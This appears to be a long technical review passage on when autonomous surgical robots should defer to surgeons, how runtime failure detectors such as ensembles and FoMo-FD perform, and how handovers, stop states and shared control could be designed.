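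No doctor read the deferred images in that study. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. They pooled the readings into a single average reader because different radiologists had read different images. Ordinary learned deferral was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone and barely above the reader alone (91.9%). Adding a third option, which gave the reader both the case and the AI's suggestion, raised this to 97.5%.

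The best version did equally well without the image, when its only input was which of 14 conditions was being assessed. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning which conditions are best handled by the AI, the reader or both together. A surgical team might get a similar benefit by deciding in advance which steps the robot performs, without estimating uncertainty during the operation.

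Several features of these studies do not carry over to surgery:

- An X-ray can wait for a doctor and looks the same when the doctor arrives. A half-finished cut may bleed during the handover, and each movement changes the scene for the next decision.
- The systems defer whole cases. *DeferredSeg* (2026) notes that this does not suit tasks in which errors concentrate along fine boundaries. A robot could be right about nearly all of a kidney and wrong about the 2 mm strip where it is about to cut.
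- Researchers can compare a doctor's and a model's answers to the same image. In an operation, only one of them makes the cut, so nobody finds out whether the other would have done better.

### When the surgeon's instruction is unclear

A robotic assistant may also need to defer because it does not know what the surgeon wants. The instruction "cut", for example, doesn't specify which instrument to use or what to cut. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a system that uses the camera image to fill in such gaps.

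The system relies on affordances, the actions a tool can perform on an object. One network finds the instruments and organs in the image, and a second describes their state, such as a grasper holding tissue. A language model then compares the request with this description and a list of affordances (for example, a cutter can cut tissue). It reports whether the tool is missing, the action is impossible or the target is unclear.

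The system then uses conformal prediction to decide whether to act. It compares each new request with 120 example requests, divided into clear and ambiguous groups, and calculates the share of each group that looks at least as unusual as the new request. With a typical setting, it acts only if that share is above 10% for the clear group and at most 10% for the ambiguous group. Otherwise it asks the surgeon.

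The test used 60 ambiguous requests that a person could resolve by looking at the image. The system resolved 35 of them (58.3%), judged nine still ambiguous and flagged 16 as uncertain. It would therefore have asked the surgeon about the other 25. By the expected-harm rule, that is acceptable if a question takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could lead the robot to cut the wrong tube, although frequent questions would be tiresome.

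Every request in the test could be resolved from the image, so the test does not show how often the system would act when it should have asked. The calibration examples also appear to have been either clear or impossible to resolve, unlike the 60 requests in the test, so the conformal guarantee may not hold. The system interpreted scenes from recorded operations, and no robot carried out the commands.

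### Whether the surgeon does better on deferred cases

The expected-harm rule needs the probability that the surgeon will make an error after taking over a case the robot has deferred. The surgeon's average error rate over all operations will usually be too low, because the deferred cases are harder. Researchers have often estimated human performance from old records. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that the people in such records did not know they were part of a team with an AI.

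That knowledge can change what people do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with severe breathing problems and decided how to treat them. Each patient could have any combination of three diseases. All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then were randomly divided into two groups that treated six more with AI. On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI. The group that saw the AI's mostly wrong predictions was right 50% of the time, and the group that instead saw the message "the model defers to you" was right 55% of the time.

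Deferring was therefore better than showing a wrong answer, but it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. When a disease was present, clinicians working without AI failed to treat it 31% of the time, and those who saw the deferral message failed 42% of the time. They may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The failure rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only two among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and training.

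This was an online survey, and the AI still showed its predictions for the other diseases, so the figures do not apply directly to a surgeon taking over a robot. But they show that a team has to measure how well the surgeon performs when the robot hands over control. Reaction time and workload may worsen that performance further.

### When the same view misleads both

Handing over works best when the surgeon has information that the robot lacks. If both rely on the same camera image, they may make the same mistake.

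A misleading view can convince a surgeon. Way and colleagues attributed 97% of the bile duct injuries they studied primarily to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technical skill. In the most common type, the neck of the gallbladder was stuck to the main bile duct and hid the cystic duct. Pulling on the gallbladder made the main duct look like its continuation, so the surgeon carefully exposed the main duct and deliberately cut it, believing it was the cystic duct. In 75% of all the operations, the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. The study included only injured patients, so it cannot show how often surgeons recognize the illusion and avoid an injury.

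AI systems can have trouble in the same places. Before cutting the cystic duct, surgeons should reach the "critical view of safety", meaning they have cleared the area and can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested an AI check of this view on 300 videos, each rated by three experts. They set the check to wrongly approve no more than about 10% of inadequate views on average. It wrongly approved 17 of the 199 views that all three experts had rejected (9%), but eight of the 39 that two experts had rejected and one had accepted (21%).

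A better network might not solve this. Of the inadequate views, those that some experts accept look most like good ones, so an accurate network scores them highest. If developers limit only the average error rate, the permitted errors will mostly be on those views. Xiang and colleagues then set a stricter threshold that limited errors on the disputed views separately. With this threshold, the check wrongly approved only two of the 39 disputed views, but the share of adequate views it approved in time fell from 35% to 10%.

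The training data can also pass human errors on to the machine. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, warn that surgeons' disagreements carry over into the labels, and that difficult operations are under-represented. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes one example, GoNoGoNet, which learned from experts' markings where it is safe to cut. When researchers ran it on videos of 11 operations with bile duct injuries, some of the actions that caused the injuries were in areas it had marked as safe. Cosma and colleagues found no study showing that any such system had reduced injuries.

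A surgeon's approval of the robot's plan is also a weaker safeguard if the two tend to make mistakes in the same cases. If the robot errs in 2% of cases, the surgeon errs in 1%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case in 5,000. If the surgeon is wrong only when the robot is too, both will be wrong in one case in 100.

New information can correct the illusion, but the surgeon has to know what to look for. In the operations that Way and colleagues studied, surgeons took 60 routine X-rays of the bile ducts using dye. Forty-three of the images showed the injury, and the surgeons read only nine of those correctly. When they took the X-ray because they suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. A robot that hands over should therefore state exactly what is uncertain, such as "this may be the main bile duct", rather than just ask the surgeon to take control.

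In the kidney operation, the surgeon may see the same misplaced outline of the tumour on the screen that misled the robot. Suppose this raises the error probability to 20% for both of them, and an error would lose 100 units. The expected loss is then 20 units if the robot continues and 20.5 if it hands over, because the handover itself adds 0.5. If an ultrasound image that added 0.3 units showed the tumour's true position and brought the surgeon's error probability back to 1%, taking the image and then handing over would reduce the expected loss to 1.8 units.

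## Detecting failure while the robot is operating

The expected-harm rule needs the robot's probability of making a mistake, and that probability can change within a second if a needle slips or blood covers the lens. Monitoring software can rarely measure it directly. Instead, the software tracks a warning signal and raises an alarm when the signal passes a threshold. Researchers have mostly used three signals:

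- Several models trained for the same task disagree about the next movement.
- The camera images are unlike those in the training data.
- The scene changes in a way that does not normally follow from the robot's commands. For example, the robot pulls on tissue and the tissue stays where it is.

### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. Developers usually train every member on the same data but start each from different random settings. The members tend to agree where the data are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse, so the spread of their answers is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less computation. It runs a single network many times with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the results.

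Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried both methods on a robot that pulls soft tissue into a desired shape. Their network receives the tissue's current shape, the target shape and the point where the gripper holds the tissue, and outputs the gripper's next movement. They trained five copies on 11,566 simulated movements of a soft box, then tested them without further training on ex vivo chicken, using a dVRK.

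The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training, but in only one of 15 trials where the researchers chose a poor grasping point, an unusually shaped piece of tissue or a target that needed two different movements in sequence, such as a fold. The dropout version failed all ten of its easy trials because switching off parts of the network spoiled the robot's movements. Thompson and colleagues therefore continued with the ensemble alone.

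### Why the change in disagreement worked better

The size of the disagreement was a poor guide to failure. Thompson and colleagues compared its distribution in successful and failed trials using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.36 for disagreement about position and 0.51 for disagreement about rotation. They then tried the change in disagreement after the robot's first movement,

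u = V₁ − V₀,

where V₀ is the variance of the five proposals before that movement and V₁ is the variance after it. With this measure, the divergences rose to 3.1 and 4.1.

The likely reason is that the raw size of the disagreement partly reflects the task. When a task calls for a large movement, the five models' outputs will usually differ by more millimetres than when it calls for a small one, even if all of them are right. Comparing disagreement at different points in the same trial removes much of this effect. If the first movement brings the tissue closer to its target, less movement remains and the outputs converge; otherwise they continue to differ. Disagreement did fall more steeply in the successful trials.

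However, the check works only after the robot has moved, which is acceptable for a gentle pull but not for a cut.

### Forty trials on chicken and beef

Thompson and colleagues set their thresholds using 30 trials on chicken, then ran 40 more, half on chicken and half on beef. Without help, the robot failed in 21 of the 40 (52.5%). The table shows how each alarm performed.

| Alarm based on | Failures missed | Needless requests for help |
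|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 4 of 19 (21.1%) |
| Rotation | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 8 of 19 (42.1%) |
| Either one | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |

After an alarm, a person took over by teleoperation and finished the task. With either the position alarm or the rotation alarm, only two of the 40 trials (5%) ended in failure.

That figure counts tasks the person finished as successes. With the position alarm, the person finished 23 of the 40 tasks and the robot finished 15, fewer than the 19 it would have completed without the alarm. The robot's own skill did not improve. A person working alone would presumably have done at least as well as the team, so the benefit of the alarm is that the person could leave 15 tasks to the robot, although two failures went unnoticed. The 52.5% also depends heavily on how many hard cases the test included, since the robot almost always succeeded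 on easy ones and failed on hard ones.

The thresholds carried over from chicken to beef without adjustment, but one failed on a new task. In ten trials of this task, a person teleoperated one arm while the ensemble controlled the other. The position alarm went off in seven trials, although only one needed help. The rotation alarm went off once, in a trial that needed help, but one case is weak evidence that this threshold transfers.

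The position alarm goes off unless disagreement falls by at least 0.310 after the first movement. That amount suited the one-arm tasks. But if the models start a new task with a disagreement below 0.310, it can't fall that far, because disagreement is measured as a variance, which can't be negative. Even a perfect first movement would then set off the alarm. Thompson and colleagues do not say whether this happened, but they conclude that the threshold needs recalibrating for the two-arm task. A threshold on the percentage fall might transfer better.

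### An ensemble for suturing

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* applied the same idea to pushing a needle through a practice pad. Its ensemble consists of diffusion policies, which generate movements by removing random noise in steps, much as the video simulators generate images. Each policy learned from about 100 demonstrations, which a program generated in a simulator using the needle's exact position.

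The robot follows the average of the proposed movements. Software compares their spread with the spread in normal runs, and a statistical test decides whether the situation is out of distribution, in which case the surgeon should take over. The barrier function is a second safeguard in case the test misses a problem. The researchers disturbed the simulated operation in four ways:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
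|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle | 12 | Detected late: dropped at step 8, detected at step 30 |
| Camera moves to a poor angle | 8 | Detected throughout |
| Pad moves before the needle goes in | 9 | Often no alarm, and the robot followed the pad |
| Pad moves after the needle goes in | 27 | Detected around step 70 |

The dropped needle probably took so long to detect because the pad or the instrument hid most of it from the camera. In the third test, it was often correct not to raise an alarm, since the training demonstrations included pads in many positions.

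The table does not show how reliable the alarm is, because at each step the researchers used the highest uncertainty from any of the runs. A detection therefore means that at least one run looked abnormal, and they give no detection rate for single runs. They let the robot continue after each alarm, so they did not test a handover. The simulator responded too slowly to run the barrier function live, so they applied it afterwards to a recorded path, where it kept the needle inside the safe region. None of the work involved a physical robot.

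The study also describes a basic weakness of disagreement as a signal, which is that models can disagree because several answers are right. If half the models would steer left around an obstacle and half would steer right, they disagree widely even though every proposed path is safe. Following the average path would be worse than following any one model, because the average leads straight into the obstacle.

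*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by drawing many proposals from one policy and calculating their entropy. Entropy stays low if the proposals form a few tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart.

### When the models share a mistake

The models in an ensemble can also give similar answers that are all wrong. Suppose five models output distances of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm for pulling the tissue when the right distance is 4 mm. The standard deviation of these distances is only about 0.6 mm, but each is wrong by at least 5 mm.

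In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car bumper deforms in a crash. A range of two standard deviations around their average should have contained the true result about 95% of the time, but it did so at only 42% of the time steps because the networks shared a bias. The range from a version with Monte Carlo dropout, which learned during training what fraction of its units to switch off, contained the true result at every step. The test covered only five simulated crashes, but it suggests that dropout does not always fail as it did on chicken.

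Adding more models to an ensemble may not help. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that process linked data such as road maps and molecules. Separately trained networks ended up making nearly the same predictions, and ensembles of ten behaved much like ensembles of five. Ensembles have done better on images, so this result may not carry over to surgical policies. But all five of Thompson and colleagues' models learned from the same simulated box, so an error in that simulation would have affected all of them.

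### Images unlike the training data

An alarm based on unfamiliar images needs only one policy and no examples of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained networks on successful runs to estimate how typical each new observation was. They tested several signals of this kind on tasks such as folding a towel. The best signal in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, so guessing would score 50%.

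The alarms did worse when conditions changed. When the researchers crumpled the towel first or used a towel of a new colour, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues say that many of these runs were slow and jerky, so the alarms may have been justified. A surgical robot would still face this problem often because each patient's organs look different.

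Something unusual in the picture may also be harmless, such as a person walking past in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents a system that shows each suspicious image to a vision-language model, together with a normal image from the same stage of the task, and asks whether the difference matters. This removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

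Römer and colleagues instead raise an alarm only when the images are unusual and the proposed movements are uncertain. With their most sensitive type of threshold, this rule detected 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. When either signal was enough to trigger the alarm, it detected every failure but also flagged 95% of successes, which would make it almost useless to a surgeon.

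### Comparing the scene with the robot's commands

A single image can look normal even when something has gone wrong. If the camera freezes, for example, each image still shows an ordinary view of the operation. The fault is noticeable only because the robot has been told to move and the picture has not changed.

FoMo-FD, which Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, describe, looks for mismatches of this kind. It learns only from successful demonstrations and checks a short window of the operation at a time:

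1. Software compresses four recent camera images into small grids of numbers.
2. A network takes these grids and the next four commands to the robot. From its training, it has learned the range of images that normally follow.
3. After the robot has carried out the four commands, the software compares the new image with that range and calculates a mismatch score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off. The window then moves forward and the process repeats.

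The score comes from a method called flow matching. During training, the network learns to turn random noise gradually into the image at the end of the window. To score a new image, the software runs this process backwards and recovers the noise that would have produced it. The score is

r = ‖ε / σ‖²,

where ε is the recovered noise and σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. An image that fits the preceding images and commands leads back to ordinary noise, while one that does not fit leads back to noise that is improbably large.

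The mismatch score works better than predicting one image and measuring the error, because a successful movement can end in slightly different ways. Using the same network, Huang and colleagues detected 95.6% of failures with the mismatch score, 19.7% with prediction error and 4.1% with the network's uncertainty about its own forecast.

To set the threshold, they ran the policy until they had 19 successful runs and recorded the highest score in each. With an error allowance of 5%, the conformal rule gives (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. The alarm goes off when the mismatch exceeds every score from those runs.

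### How well FoMo-FD detected failures

Huang and colleagues tested four tasks. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle or placed a ring over a post. On a real dVRK with artificial tissue, it pulled tissue aside or inserted a small tube called a shunt. The 20 types of failure included bad grasps, misalignment, disturbances such as tissue moving unexpectedly, and faults in the camera or the robot's movements. Of the 400 runs, 320 failed and 80 succeeded.

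Using a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of the 80 successful runs (2.5%). With so few successful runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%. The results also varied with the random settings at the start of training. Across four versions of the network trained from different settings, the average detection rate was 93.4% (standard deviation 2.4 percentage points) and the average false alarm rate was 4.7% (standard deviation 4.1 percentage points), so the main version did somewhat better than average.

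The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. FoMo-FD missed only three of these, but 11 of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself. Its 87.8% detection rate on those natural failures is probably the better guide to how it would perform in use.

Huang and colleagues also built alarms based on the other two signals and tested them on the same runs. All three had a false alarm rate of 2.5%, but they detected very different failures:

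| Failure | FoMo-FD | Unusual images | Disagreement among three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Blood covers the view of the needle | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Arm drifts sideways with the ring | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring is not lined up with the post | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
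| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All 20 types | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% |

Disagreement performed poorly here because it measures the policies' uncertainty about the next movement, not whether the last one worked. Three policies can agree on the next movement while the needle is slipping. The commands helped FoMo-FD, but much of its advantage came from checking several images in sequence. Without the commands, it still detected 83.4% of failures.

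The position of the camera mattered even more. With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, FoMo-FD detected only 46.2% of failures and missed every misaligned ring. This is a serious obstacle for keyhole surgery, because the wrist cameras that the SRT-H team used were too bulky to fit through the cuts. Detection with the fixed camera rose to 64.1% when either FoMo-FD or the unusual-image signal could raise an alarm by crossing its threshold, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

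### One second of delay

For the failures that FoMo-FD detected, the wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay varied widely. Blood on the view took 0.07 seconds to detect, while a needle in an unfamiliar starting position took 3.44 seconds.

Whether a second is fast enough to detect a failure depends on what the robot is doing. Even a 3.44-second delay is acceptable when the robot has dropped a needle. But the needle on Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot cut at 2 mm per second, so it would travel about 2 mm in 0.98 seconds and nearly 7 mm in 3.44 seconds, which is more than the planned margin.

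When an action can't be undone, the warning has to come before the robot acts. Before the robot makes contact, *ContactGuard* (2026) estimates the probability that a proposed series of movements will fail, and it can block them. Most other monitors react to a failure that has already begun.

### What the false-alarm guarantee leaves out

If future successful runs resemble the 19 calibration runs, conformal prediction guarantees that FoMo-FD will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of them, on average, for each camera. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the alarm will miss, because the calculation included no failures.

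An alarm that ignored the cameras and produced random scores would satisfy the same guarantee. It would flag about 5% of successful runs, those scoring above the highest of 19 earlier scores, but it would also catch only about 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues found something close to this when they used the same rule and the same 19 runs to set a threshold for the network's forecast uncertainty. With the wrist camera, this threshold produced no false alarms but missed nearly 96% of failures. The mismatch score's 95.6% detection rate was measured on 20 chosen types of failure and is not guaranteed for other types.

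Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method and add that a guarantee about failures would require data on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show that limiting the share of missed alarms to ε takes about 1/ε examples of unsafe situations, so a limit of 1% needs about 100. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a similar approach, using states that a person has marked as errors, and notes that a stricter limit on misses can mean more false alarms.

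A surgical team could use phantoms to collect 100 examples of a robot cutting into a tumour. The guarantee would then cover similar cuts in similar phantoms. Recordings of human surgery are another source of examples. *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2026) trains a detector on labelled errors, using video, the instruments' movements and written descriptions of each kind of error. A detector trained this way can recognise mistakes that a monitor trained only on successes would classify as normal, but it may miss kinds of error that nobody has labelled.

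Even the guarantee about false alarms holds only if the data are exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its method breaks this assumption, although its threshold worked well in practice on a two-armed robot.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the signals

All three signals can stay low while the needle enters a tumour. Suppose the patient model shows a kidney tumour 7 mm from its true position, and the robot starts a cut that will enter it. Every policy in the ensemble receives the same wrong position, so they all propose the same cut. The camera shows ordinary kidney tissue, much like the training images, and the tissue parts under the needle as expected for that command.

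None of the experiments above tested anything like this. Thompson and colleagues' robot pulled tissue, and FoMo-FD's four tasks involved no cutting. Almost all the failures also changed something the camera could see, such as the position of a needle or the shape of the tissue.

Detectors can also miss visible mistakes if the robot carries them out smoothly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movement and another for steady movement that does not accomplish the task. The second uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress. But a robot that neatly clips the wrong duct would still appear to be making progress.

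FoMo-FD has a related weakness, because it judges each image by the ones just before it. If the gripper already holds the wrong duct when those images begin, closing the clip on that duct is a normal continuation. Huang and colleagues suggest adding checks on the steps of the procedure. Such a check could require the surgeon to confirm the anatomy before the clip closes on the duct. A check for the hidden tumour would need an independent measurement, such as ultrasound.

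## Whether a surgeon can take over in time

An alarm prevents harm only if someone can act on it soon enough. A handover has five stages:

1. The software detects a problem.
2. It alerts the surgeon.
3. The surgeon works out what is happening.
4. The surgeon takes the controls.
5. The surgeon acts, for example by withdrawing the needle.

If the robot keeps moving throughout, the distance it travels is

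d = v (t_detect + t_respond),

where v is its speed, t_detect is the time for the first stage and t_respond is the time for the other four. The needle on Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot cut at 2 mm per second, and FoMo-FD's alarm came about one second after a failure began. If the surgeon then needs two seconds, the needle travels 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 mm, which is the whole planned margin.

### How long people take to respond

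Two seconds is probably optimistic for a surgeon to take over, but there is little surgical evidence to check this against. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2022 review, notes that researchers rarely assess handover when they automate surgical tasks. The closest experiment used a surgical console for a driving task.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues had 15 people with driving licences control a simulated car from a da Vinci console, with pieces of a steering wheel attached to the hand controls. While the car drove itself, the participants kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded and the car gave up control, three seconds before it would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in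 two of the four scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the other two, where the alarm was therefore false.

Participants took 2.82 seconds on average to take over in runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs that did not, which left them almost no time to steer. How quickly they took over did not predict whether they crashed. The researchers also measured participants' understanding of the scene with questions after each run. This understanding predicted whether they crashed in the last two scenarios, but across all four the link could have been due to chance. With practice, participants understood the scene better but did not take over any faster.

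False alarms also increased collisions, mostly with the kerb, in the second scenario. Nothing was wrong, but the alarm startled people into taking over while a car was coming towards them.

In other driving research, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports a similar overall mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in different studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times end at the driver's first deliberate input, which may not be the right one. A surgeon who is already watching with both hands on the controls should respond faster than someone typing a message, but a partly cut kidney is harder to interpret than a road.

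A fairer test would use surgeons and a surgical emergency. *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* describes a suitable scenario, a simulated kidney cancer operation in which severe bleeding starts from a source hidden beneath the kidney. The teams were practising with a teleoperated robot, but researchers could use the same scenario to time a handover from an autonomous one.

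### Stopping before asking for help

If the robot stops as soon as the alarm goes off, the surgeon's response time no longer affects how far the needle travels. The table assumes a cutting speed of 2 mm per second and an immediate stop.

| Detection delay | Surgeon's response | Distance if the robot keeps cutting | Distance if it stops at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 s | 6 mm | 2 mm |
| 1 s | 2.7 s | 7.4 mm | 2 mm |
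| 3.44 s (FoMo-FD's slowest average for one type of failure) | 2.7 s | 12.3 mm | 6.9 mm |

In the last row, stopping at the alarm is too late, so the robot would have to cut more slowly or check its position before cutting.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, describe a stop that persists until someone releases it. Their humanoid robot fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations, and it has three layers of protection:

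- **Navigation.** The robot slows down as it approaches the surgeon's working area and stops at the boundary.
- **Handing over objects.** A vision-language model monitors the robot and the surgeon. If they come unexpectedly close, the robot backs away, and it resumes by itself once the model classifies the scene as safe.
- **Whole-body supervision.** Separate software monitors the robot for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking. It can override both other layers and stop the robot.

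The third layer follows a simple rule:

stopped now = anomaly now OR (stopped before AND no release signal).

The robot therefore cannot restart just because the warning signal drops for a moment, as can happen when smoke briefly clears from a camera. The release signal also has no effect while the anomaly is present.

The force sensor triggered a stop in 0.02 seconds, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds to respond. At the kidney robot's cutting speed, the needle would travel 0.04 mm before the sensor triggered a stop and nearly 10 mm before the model responded. But a force sensor reacts only to abnormal force, and a needle entering a tumour may not produce any. In tests where the cameras could not see the hazard, the robot responded safely in two of five trials without the third layer and in all five with it. This result is encouraging, but five trials are too few to show how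 reliable the layer is.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm may be the only thing holding a bleeding vessel closed. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 experts in ten countries how a team should detach a teleoperated robot from a patient in an emergency. Most were surgeons or bedside assistants, and two-thirds had been through at least one such emergency.

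All 40 experts who voted on the question agreed that a robot arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. A smaller share, 83%, agreed that the surgeon should stop operating immediately even if the bleeding is not yet under control. All 42 voters wanted the instruments removed at once if nobody can control the bleeding or if the patient's heart or breathing is failing. These are expert opinions, not measured outcomes, but they show that no single stop command suits every emergency.

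An autonomous robot would need a safe state for each arm at each step. For the kidney operation, these might be:

| Situation | Safe first response | Time pressure on the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing the kidney from fat | Stop both arms | Low |
| Cutting while the artery is clamped | Switch off the needle, keep holding the tumour and leave the clamp on | High, because the kidney has no oxygen |
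| Pressing on a bleeding vessel | Keep pressing and stop the other arms | High, because the team must prepare another way to stop the bleeding |

In the second situation, releasing the clamp would restore the kidney's oxygen but make the half-finished cut bleed.

Stop commands designed for other kinds of robot could be dangerous in surgery. *HATS* (2026) describes a system that uses several robot arms to record training data. When the operator says "stop", the two assisting arms halt and return to their starting positions. This is sensible on a workbench, but during an operation the return movement could pull an instrument off a bleeding artery.

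### How often the alarm would go off

FoMo-FD raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs, each of which covered one short task. Suppose an operation has 50 steps, with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.72.

About 72% of operations would have at least one false alarm, and the average would be 1.25 per operation. The 72% assumes that the alarms are independent. If they are not, for example because one patient's kidney looks unusual to the software, fewer operations would have any false alarms, but those that do would have several.

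Reducing the 72% to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step. To guarantee that rate, the conformal method would require about 475 successful runs for calibration, whereas Huang and colleagues used 19. With a higher threshold, the system would also miss more failures.

As the robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its alarms are false. If it fails in 1% of steps and the alarm catches 96% of failures, about 28% of alarms are real. If better training cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, only about 4% are real with the same alarm. The surgeon then has good reason to expect any given alarm to be false, and may start to dismiss alarms without looking, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

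Frequent requests for help can also make the robot pointless, because many surgeons would rather teleoperate than be interrupted so often. The position alarm in the soft-tissue study by Thompson and colleagues went off in 21% of trials that would have succeeded anyway. At that rate, a 50-step operation would have about ten needless interruptions. If each took 30 seconds, they would add more than five minutes, some of it while the artery was clamped.

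One remedy is for the robot to pause and measure again at the first alarm, and to call the surgeon only if the problem persists or the next step is irreversible. The software should also limit retries, or a repeated failure could go unreported.

### Ways to share control

Thompson and colleagues distinguish two ways to decide when a person takes control. The person can decide, which requires constantly watching the robot and predicting what it will do next, or the robot can sound an alarm to request a takeover. A surgical system would need both, because the surgeon may notice a problem that the alarm misses.

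If the robot asks for approval before each irreversible step, the surgeon can decide while the needle is stationary, which largely avoids the problem of reaction time. In Kilmer and colleagues' experiment, the supervisor judged about 12 proposed plans per operation, including rejected ones, and that workload seems manageable. However, approving a plan beforehand cannot prevent an error that begins during the cut.

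A preview of the robot's movements can give some warning during the action. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that shows the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion and refreshes every half second. The robot did household tasks such as folding a towel, and the operator held a controller throughout. A warning of 1.5 seconds is too short for a surgeon who needs 2.7 seconds to take over. The display could show a whole cut if the planner had already worked it out, but SRT-H's low-level policy generates only about two seconds of movement at a time.

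Transferring control can cause an error if the surgeon's hand controls and the instruments are in different positions. *ROVE* (2026) cites research on robot hands in which such a mismatch caused abrupt jumps and worse performance afterwards. A 3 mm jump would use up half the kidney tumour's margin. Jiang and colleagues prevent jumps by aligning the controller with the robot's current position at takeover, so that only later hand movements move the robot.

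The surgeon does not always have to take over completely. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which is about general-purpose robots, has one mode for full takeover and another in which the robot stays in charge while the person makes small corrections. In the simplest form of blending, the robot executes

u = (1 − β) u_robot + β u_surgeon,

where β is the surgeon's share of control, from 0 to 1. Blending suits small corrections in the same general direction. As with an ensemble, averaging two safe but opposite movements can produce a dangerous one, so a large disagreement should stop the robot or give the surgeon full control.

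Spoken corrections let the surgeon keep both hands on the instruments. In *HATS*, commands such as "pause" and "retry" take priority over the robot's plan. But saying a command takes time, as does recognising it in software, so an emergency stop also needs a button or pedal.

The surgeon and robot can also divide the work by task. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon. In one study with ten participants, a camera that moved by itself cut task time by about 25%. In another, a robot that did part of the needle handling cut suturing time by 20%. Most of the studies used phantoms, and the rest used simulations or ex vivo tissue.

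All these designs assume that the person's correction is better than the robot's action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three general tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, and by the researchers' measure their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Surgeons may do better at their own work. But the finding about stalling is worrying, because a robot could cut smoothly into a hidden tumour with a needle and the surgeon might not step in.

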